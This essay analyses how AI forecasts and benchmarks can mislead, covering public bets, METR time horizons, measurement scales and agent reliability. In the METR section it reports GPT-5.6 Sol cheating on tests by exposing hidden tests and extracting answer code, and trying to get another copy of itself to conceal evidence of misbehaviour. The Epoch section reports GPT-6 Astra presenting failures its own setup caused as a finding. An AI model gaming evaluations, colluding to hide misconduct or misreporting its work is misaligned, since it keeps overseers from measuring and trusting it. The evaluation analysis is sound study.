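Advocates can move goalposts by making a target easier to reach. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, Sam Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and said OpenAI generally meant a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Matching people in many fields is much easier than outperforming them at most paid work. Someone who predicted AGI under the charter's definition and claimed success under Altman's would have moved the goalposts, even if both definitions are reasonable.

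Companies can also choose which tests to talk about. In an October 2026 article on GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results, EconoTimes notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% and gave no result on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work. GDPval is much closer to the charter's definition of AGI than a set of puzzle games is. The omission doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding anything, because the score may have been good or OpenAI may not have run the test. A company could avoid this doubt by committing to a list of benchmarks before it trains a model and reporting all the results.

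Forecasters can move a date instead of a test. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the same prediction with the date quietly pushed back. The later prediction differs somewhat, since it leaves out physical work but covers every digital task. Still, Musk did not explain what had gone wrong with the earlier one. Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet both times, and reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered in 2024 to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not respond to Marcus's offers.

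A missed date doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong about the direction, or even badly wrong about the speed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd also scored his own March 2025 forecasts and found them too slow. Changing a forecast is fair when the forecaster first admits how the old one performed, as Todd did.

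### Scott Alexander's bet on image generation

A public bet makes both sides choose a test, a deadline and a judge before they know the result. In June 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a complicated request but often combined them wrongly. Scott Alexander expected the problem to go away soon. A reader, Vitor, thought the errors came from DALL-E 2's lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI.

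Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give the best available model five prompts, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. If the bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

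Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff judge the pictures. They credited him with one prompt out of five, and he withdrew the claim.

| Date | Image model | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
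| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The bet's terms were lenient. A model that got each image right only 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of at least one good image in ten for a given prompt, and about a 77% chance of winning the bet. But GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, so the leniency didn't decide the result.

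The outcome showed that image models could handle prompts like these within three years, but it didn't settle Vitor's theory, because he and Alexander had never agreed that success on three of these prompts would count as "truly solving" the problem. Surge AI had asked in its later check how well the bet measured image understanding. Alexander himself reported that GPT-4o still failed a more crowded prompt, with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper.

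In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet on its specific terms but denies that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole. Marcus was not a party to the bet and had not called its prompts decisive, so he did not move the goalposts. However, he had long argued that failures like DALL-E's meant AI needed fundamentally new approaches, and a claim like that can't be tested until someone specifies which pictures would refute it.

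### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus has since made a bet of his own, with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same with a new novel
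- write accurate, engaging biographies and obituaries
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

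The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Some tailoring to each task is fine, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel that both men accept will decide.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth making. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. Even if AI does the other seven tasks, it must also do at least one of the three involving books, screenplays and discoveries for Brundage to win.

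Marcus and Brundage have already had to change the terms. They specified that the biographies and obituaries should match those in The New York Times. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they narrowed it to proofs that build on existing formal libraries and required a perfect score on a test of 20 papers. These changes were fair because both men agreed to them before anyone knew the result.

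In September 2026 Marcus, who is a party to the bet, put the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero". The panel will decide, and his count seems low for at least two tasks. De Toffoli and Duede describe a "tsunami" of AI-generated formal proofs, although the bet requires a perfect score on 20 papers. GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games very efficiently, but those are small turn-based puzzles, and the bet covers almost any new video game. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify as a discovery made with little human help, because Alpöge provided months of guidance. Marcus can raise that objection without moving the goalposts, because the bet's terms have included that condition from the start.

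Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they did not say what fewer would show. Brundage loses whether AI does seven of the tasks or none, so the panel should publish its verdict on each task.

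## Failures that show a trend measures the wrong thing

A test's *validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability people take it to measure. A real trend in test scores can still mislead people about ability if the scores depend partly on something else.

A test's average score already accounts for ordinary failures, so they don't threaten its validity. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, its 70% score reflects the 300 mistakes, and listing them adds nothing. A few unusual failures can cast much more doubt on the test by revealing how the model got its right answers. Suppose a teacher's answer key wrongly gives 17 × 24 as 391 (it is 408), and one student writes 391. Perhaps one honest student in 200 would make exactly that mistake, but nearly everyone who had copied the key would. The mistake is therefore almost 200 times as likely if the student copied, which casts doubt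 on all the student's right answers too.

Language models can also score well on a test without using the ability it is meant to measure. Some were trained on the test answers, which researchers call contamination. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4 solved a colour puzzle by sorting code numbers. Perturbation studies look for such shortcuts.

A shortcut distorts a trend only if models come to rely on it more. Suppose last year's model scored 60% and used shortcuts for 5% of its successes, while this year's model scores 75% and uses them for 40% of its successes. The score has risen by 15 points, but the share of tasks solved without shortcuts has fallen from 57% to 45%. If both models had used shortcuts for 5% of their successes, nearly all of the rise would have come from tasks solved without them.

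### Three time horizons for one model

METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

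The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate is beyond the suite's reliable range |

The last estimate is at least 24 times the first. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 24-fold increase would take more than 16 months. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

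The scoring rule has a large effect on the results. Suppose a model attempts long tasks 100 times. It succeeds honestly in 30 runs, fails honestly in 40 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester discards the cheating runs and 60% if cheating counts as success. The effect on the time horizon is even larger. On a curve as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, moving from 30% to 60% multiplies the horizon by about eight, provided the odds of success shift by the same factor at every task length.

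None of the three rules measures how often the model would have succeeded without cheating, which is what the tester wants to know. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it may cheat on a task it could have done properly. Discarding the runs where it cheated overstates its ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

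METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result is not independent evidence for the trend.

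Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Because the result depends on the scoring rule, a critic who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that progress had stalled, and an advocate who saw only the 270-hour figure might wrongly conclude that ability had jumped.

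METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so rewriting the instructions could change a model's horizon. METR's usual rule also applies only to the cheating it detects. If a later model cheated just as often but hid it better, its horizon would rise even if its honest ability had not improved. This is a realistic worry because METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

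### Work that a computer can't easily score

A test can also cover too narrow a range of tasks, even if no model cheats on it. A computer can score the tasks in METR's original suite. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress on them may be faster than progress elsewhere.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check might not have seen the same speed-up. Progress on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, did not accelerate in the same way, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier results to compare, so it could easily have missed a change.

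METR has seen a similar contrast within single models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) later called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, with the qualifier "on verifiable tasks".

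In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment more directly, using work that matters for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR researchers scored the designs and, Newsroom America reports, considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This may be the task METR (2026) used on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which comes from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

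Designing evaluations is a large part of METR's own work, and AI companies need people who can do it. A model that writes excellent code for a badly chosen experiment has not done the research, so these failures matter much more for forecasts of automated research than the car wash answer does.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report results from the October round of Epoch's test of AI models on its own staff's work. They scored six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, against the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

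In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what those models could do, even though its own setup had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgment.

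In November, Hong tested six models on real Epoch tasks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own Capabilities Index, one of the main measures of AI progress. None met the employee standard. So leading the index did not mean that a model could do Epoch's work as well as its employees are expected to.

Even in programming, passing the tests is easier than doing acceptable work. In a METR study published in March 2026, four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed AI-written fixes from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automated tests. Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them human-written fixes that their projects had adopted. They accepted 68% of those, and the estimate of roughly half is already adjusted for this inconsistency.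 The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, as a human programmer would. The study therefore shows how much the test score overstated the agents' finished work, but it is weaker evidence of what they could have done with feedback.

### What the trend's defenders can reply

There are few of these tasks, so a model that fails 11 out of 11 could still have a true success rate of up to about 24% on similar tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. Epoch's tasks also came from one small research institute, so they don't represent office work in general.

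Some of the results also depend on the grader's taste. METR's researchers may have firm views about what makes a good evaluation, and a different group might have found a few of the models' designs useful. One remedy is to have the same graders also mark human work, as the maintainers did. They accepted 68% of the human fixes, so comparing the AI fixes with a perfect score would have been misleading.

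Selection affects Epoch's result too. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers retire every task that a model learns to do, no model will ever pass the remaining tasks, however good models become. Epoch disclosed the removal, so readers can add the task back. Keeping retired tasks in the count would avoid this problem when a test is tracked over several years.

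Earlier models may well have done worse. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho previously tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the evaluations that models designed a year ago "clearly below the bar", but newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Someone told only that none of the designs was useful would miss that improvement.

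All-or-nothing standards tend to hide progress in this way. Suppose a piece of work must meet ten requirements, and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65% per requirement, it produces fully acceptable work about 1% of the time. At 80% it does so about 11% of the time, and at 90% about 35%. A model that improved from 65% to 80%, a large gain, would still fail about 89% of tasks. The employer would be wrong to infer from those failures that the model hadn't improved, even though it is right not to hand over the work at either level.

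The most important reply is that a gap in level doesn't show a lack of progress. Suppose the time horizon on real work is always 1/k of the horizon on benchmark tasks. The two horizons then double at the same rate, and real work runs behind by

delay = log₂(k) × doubling time

Naam gives figures for k. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios stayed constant and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, horizons on real work would lag behind the extrapolated ones by 18 or 19 months. That delay would matter a lot to someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but the trend would be just as steep.

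Naam also reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon did. This challenges the trend more seriously than any list of failures, since it concerns the slope. But the evidence is still early and covers only four months at one company. Employees may also give a better model harder work, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the model improved. Naam is also comparing OpenAI's data with extrapolations from another index, and those extrapolations could be wrong even if METR's direct measurements are right.

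Defenders can't show that judgment is improving as fast as coding, either. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. To compare the two rates, researchers would need to give the same judgment tasks to several generations of models and have the same graders score all the results without knowing which model produced them.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said that capabilities were clearly rising very rapidly "in some sense", but that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact. The failures at Epoch and METR count against the stronger claim that METR's chart directly measures how much paid work AI can take over.

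### Whether a point is always worth the same

A test can measure the right ability and still give a false impression of how fast that ability is growing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a natural unit. People call this the Y-axis objection, after the vertical axis of a chart.

A rise from 40% to 50% on a benchmark may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 60%, because the benchmark's designers decided how many questions to include at each level of difficulty. If 20 of 100 mathematics problems need the same technique, a model that learns it will jump by 20 points. Scores can usually still show which of two models is better. But anyone who claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down is comparing the sizes of gains, which requires units that are equal across the scale, as degrees Celsius are.

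The choice of unit can reverse the conclusion. Suppose long tasks consist of one-hour steps, one failed step ruins the whole task, and each new model fails half as many steps as the last.

| Model | Steps failed | Steps completed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| Second | 5% | 95% | 13.5 hours |
| Third | 2.5% | 97.5% | 27 hours |
| Fourth | 1.25% | 98.75% | 55 hours |

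Three accurate charts of the same four models show different trends. A chart of steps completed shows progress slowing down, with gains of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points. A chart of hours shows it speeding up, with gains of about 7, 14 and 28 hours. When the hours are plotted on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, as on METR's chart, progress is steady.

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve the problem by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. As Lewis describes it, the formula is

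score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ is the S-shaped curve used in item response theory. With α set to 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%.

Epoch assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, and this assumption determines the size of a unit. Other shapes can fit the results about as well but would give different gaps between models. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the overall picture would look much the same. Even replacing every score with the model's rank changes the picture little, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97.

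Lewis uses ranks to explain what he sees as the bigger problem. On a chart of ranks, a company could create a burst of apparent progress by releasing 100 small upgrades instead of one large one. Something similar could happen on Epoch's index. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the scores partly reflect what the designers were doing. Lewis suggests that this could explain why Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both appeared to accelerate in 2024. If so, the two measures corroborate each other less than they seem to.

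The objection applies less to time horizons, because an hour is a real unit. A task that takes a person ten hours is twice as long as one that takes five, regardless of who designed the test. Some errors in the unit also barely affect the trend's slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47% but barely changed the doubling time.

Hours of human work are not units of AI ability. Lewis points out that if they were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, because the time horizon more than doubled. METR avoids this absurd result by using a logarithmic scale, but that requires assuming that every doubling is an equal advance.

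That assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty stays nearly flat. If a model improved at a constant rate, its horizon would grow quickly through that range, and METR's chart would show a spurt. Some of the growth while leading models had horizons of a few minutes could therefore be an artefact of the scale. The recent speed-up is harder to explain this way, because the leading horizons are now many hours long, and Fithian found that difficulty rises almost evenly with the logarithm of human time outside the flat stretch. If anything, the flat stretch made earlier progress look faster than it was, so the later acceleration in ability would be larger than the chart suggests. The main doubt is about the very longest tasks, for which METR has the least data.

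The Y-axis objection applies equally to critics who say that AI progress is stalling. A model that goes from 96% to 98% on a benchmark gains only two points but halves its errors. Epoch's 65% also does not mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the institute's work, as Hong and colleagues say themselves, because the models may have met the easier requirements first.

A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by predicting a measurement, such as METR's 50% time horizon on a fixed set of tasks at the end of 2027. Predicting when AI will replace researchers also requires knowing which score corresponds to that ability. The top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index still fall short of Epoch's employee standard, so nobody has yet observed what index score a model that meets the standard would have.

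## Failures that would change a forecast

People who follow AI progress usually care more about what work AI will do than about what it will score. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This forecast has the form "by year Y, AI will do work W". Even with a valid measure, such a forecast assumes that scores will keep following the curve and that the measured skill is enough for the work. A failure can count against the forecast by casting doubt on either assumption.

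The forecaster also has to define the work. OpenAI reported that it had already met its earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. By this it meant a system that can handle clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, relays figures OpenAI published two months later, which show that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The two statements are compatible, because the goal didn't include a success rate. A forecaster who wants failures to count has to say how often AI will succeed and how much help it will get.

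### How far progress would have to fall short

A *prediction interval* is a range that a forecaster expects to contain a future measurement with a stated probability. Cotra's January forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40, so her 60% interval was about 15 to 40 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance to a result below that range, so a result just under 15 hours would have been only mildly surprising. To name a result that would change their mind, a forecaster needs a wider interval, such as 95%.

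Suppose a forecaster starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and expects it to keep doubling every 3.6 months. The central forecast for a year later is

40 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 400 hours

Measurement error largely determines how far below 400 hours a result must fall to count against the forecast. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to an error of a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. If the first and last measurements have independent errors of that size, the errors combine to a factor of nearly six, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about 70 to 2,400 hours.

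| Error in each measurement | Time allowed | Central forecast | Bottom of the 95% interval | Result if horizons double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | One year | 400 hours | 70 hours | 130 hours |
| 2-fold | One year | 400 hours | 150 hours | 130 hours |
| 3.5-fold | Two years | 4,100 hours | 690 hours | 430 hours |

With the larger error, progress could slow to METR's old rate for a year and the result would still fall inside the interval. The forecaster would need either better measurements or a second year to notice the slowdown. A result of 60 hours after one year would fall outside the interval and favour the seven-month rate over the 3.6-month rate by about 6 to 1. These intervals assume that the forecaster is certain about the doubling time, so intervals that included uncertainty about it would be wider.

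The forecaster has to fix the interval, the tasks and the scoring rules before seeing the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours or over 270 depending on how METR counted cheating, so a forecaster who hadn't chosen a rule could have picked whichever result fit the forecast. The forecast should also concern the best model available on the date, because one company's disappointing release doesn't show that progress at the frontier has slowed. A very wide interval, such as 10 to 10,000 hours, deserves little credit for being right because it would be hard to get wrong.

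Results can also exceed the expected range. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They brought their forecasts forward and also checked the model for mistakes, which is the right response to such an unlikely result.

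METR's estimate is uncertain, though. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have fit the model's forecast better. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

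A moderate shortfall may change only the date of a forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked AI 2027, a scenario they had published with colleagues in April 2025. They found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, events predicted for 33 months after publication would take about 51 months, and the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario set in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later revised the 65% to about 75%, and by November the group estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

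### Failures that persist or get worse

An average score can rise for years while one kind of failure persists. If models always fail the same 10% of a benchmark's tasks, their score can still climb from 50% to nearly 90%, with little sign of a limit until the curve flattens. A failure that persists through several generations of models can therefore be earlier evidence of a limit than the average score.

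A task on which better models do worse would be a stronger warning. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected 11 sets of tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, identifies four possible causes:

- The model repeats a memorised sequence when the prompt asks for something else.
- It imitates an undesirable pattern in its training data.
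- It answers an easier question contained in the task.
- The solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a task called *hindsight neglect* that illustrates the last cause. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose the bet had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and the person won. Taking it was still a mistake, since it loses $85 on average. But in the prompt's solved examples, every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost, so a model could match them all by looking only at the outcome. Larger models did worse on bets where the outcome didn't match the odds.

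*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell with size and then rose again. When the prompt included one worked example, all 11 trends became either U-shaped or flat. A forecast that extended the downward curves would have been wrong for more than half the tasks. McKenzie also reports performance that improves with size and then declines, so extending an upward curve is risky too.

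*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of failure on individual questions. It identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones from the same families. These problems make up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. On them, Meta's smaller Llama models scored 48 to 68% and the larger ones 41 to 54%.

The paper describes the effect as very large, but selecting the problems on which larger models did worse exaggerates it, and some of the gaps would probably shrink on a rerun. The title also suggests that the failures partly reflect performance rather than underlying ability, since the ranking reversed when models had to answer briefly. The paper compares models of different sizes within a family, whereas a capability trend follows the leading model from one generation to the next.

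Models can also become less accurate when they reason for longer, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows on some tasks. This matters for forecasts because longer reasoning has been one source of recent progress, and it won't help with work that resembles those tasks. However, the researchers designed the tasks to produce this effect, so the results don't show how much real work resembles them.

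If a failure persists through two or three generations of models, a forecaster has reason to look for a cause. The case for a lasting limit is much stronger if the failure also survives a better prompt and the developers' attempts to fix it. The formatting mistake in *LatentMD* persisted in six of seven newer models, but a program that checks the output could probably catch it, so it wouldn't delay much work.

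### Tasks that hold up the rest of the work

Even if the curve continues, AI may not be able to do the work. Suppose a project has 100 steps, all of which have to succeed. An AI that succeeds at each step 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes the project with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If any mistake ruins the project, an AI that fails 1% of steps will complete about 37% of 100-step projects. To complete 95% of them, it would have to fail no more than about one step in 2,000. But if it still fails 1% of steps and can repair half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 61%, and if it can repair nine out of ten, to 90%. Failure to recover from a mistake can therefore be more informative than the mistake itself.

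A *bottleneck task* is one that must succeed for a larger piece of work to succeed. Suppose a project has 100 steps that must all succeed, and an AI succeeds 99.9% of the time at 99 of them but only 10% of the time at the last one. It finishes 9% of projects. Perfecting the other 99 steps would raise this to just 10%, while improving the weak step to 90% would raise it to 82%. That improvement to the weak step would raise the average success rate across all 100 steps only from 99.0% to 99.8%.

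Dominic Coey uses the same arithmetic in *On Jaggedness* (2026) to argue that one weak skill may do little to limit AI's economic effects. His model is an O-ring model, which economists named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Output is the product of the skill levels at all the tasks. But people can take over the tasks at which they are better, so the best possible output is

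output = max(H₁, A₁) × max(H₂, A₂) × … × max(Hₙ, Aₙ)

where H is human skill at a task and A is the AI's skill. The table compares two AIs that produce equally little on their own.

| Who does the work | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Even AI alone | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Even AI with people | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
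| Uneven AI alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uneven AI with people | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The even AI adds nothing, because people are better at every task. The uneven AI raises output by half once a person takes over the third task. Its 0.20 would be decisive evidence against a forecast that AI will soon do this work alone, but not against a forecast that AI will make the work much more productive.

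Coey's model depends on separating the tasks cheaply, and he recognises that some jobs are too messy for this. If tasks 2 and 3 have to stay together, it is better to give both to a person, and output falls from 0.78 to 0.63. He expects employers to respond by reorganising jobs, since today's job descriptions predate AI. Reorganising seems plausible for routine office work but harder where one person needs to keep the whole problem in mind.

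Cotra similarly asks whether a software project that takes a person a year is really a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any length, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough could itself be a two-month task. An AI that couldn't divide the work would get stuck at the start, even if it could write each part well.

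Separating tasks is easier if the AI knows when to ask for help. Coey points out that an AI would be very valuable if it could send a task to a person exactly when the person is better at it. Recent tests suggest that AI agents are improving unevenly at this skill.

### Accuracy and consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent can issue refunds or change bookings. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the software tools fail.

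They measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails with the formula

C = average of (2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. Two agents with the same accuracy can get very different results:

| Agent | Accuracy | C |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds at nine tasks, always fails a tenth | 90% | 1 |
| Succeeds 90% of the time at every task | 90% | 0.64 |
| Succeeds half the time at every task | 50% | 0 |
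| Always fails | 0% | 1 |

If an agent fails at one particular task, users can learn not to give it that task, but if it could fail at any task, somebody has to check all its work.

Accuracy rose substantially over the period, while an overall reliability score combining consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency stayed low even in the leading models. Models became better at estimating their overall chance of success. To hand tasks over to people at the right moment, an AI would need to tell which of its own answers are wrong, and on GAIA models did not become noticeably better at this.

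Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also explain this. A weak model that always fails scores a perfect 1, and its score drops to 0 as it improves to succeeding half the time, so consistency can fall for a time as a model becomes competent.

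Consistency must also become high as accuracy approaches 100%. At 95% accuracy, C can't be lower than 0.81, and at 99% it can't be lower than 0.96. Low consistency is therefore a serious objection to a forecast that assumes 80 or 90% accuracy will be enough for AI to work unsupervised, but it poses no separate obstacle to a forecast that accuracy on the relevant work will approach 100%. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available.

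### When the worst case matters, and when the best case does

Every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks, so people who judge AI by its worst results tend to see slow progress. Coey argues that worst-case performance is a lagging indicator, and thinks that relying on it here is closer to the opposite of caution. Suppose an AI's strongest skill is 16 times its weakest, relative to people, and every skill doubles each year. When its weakest skill reaches human level, its strongest will be at 16 times human level, having passed people four years earlier. A government that waited for the last basic mistake to disappear would start preparing four years after AI had overtaken people at something important.

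This is a good argument about when AI will start to have large effects, but it doesn't apply to whether a particular system is safe to use where a single error could be catastrophic. Coey accepts this and gives the example of a chatbot that contributes to a user's psychosis. For that kind of harm, the relevant measure is the worst case, and a high average doesn't make up for a bad worst case.

Rabanser and colleagues cite two targets that engineers use in dangerous industries: a safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, and an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that an AI meets the first target, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a dangerous failure, far more than a benchmark with a few hundred tasks can provide.

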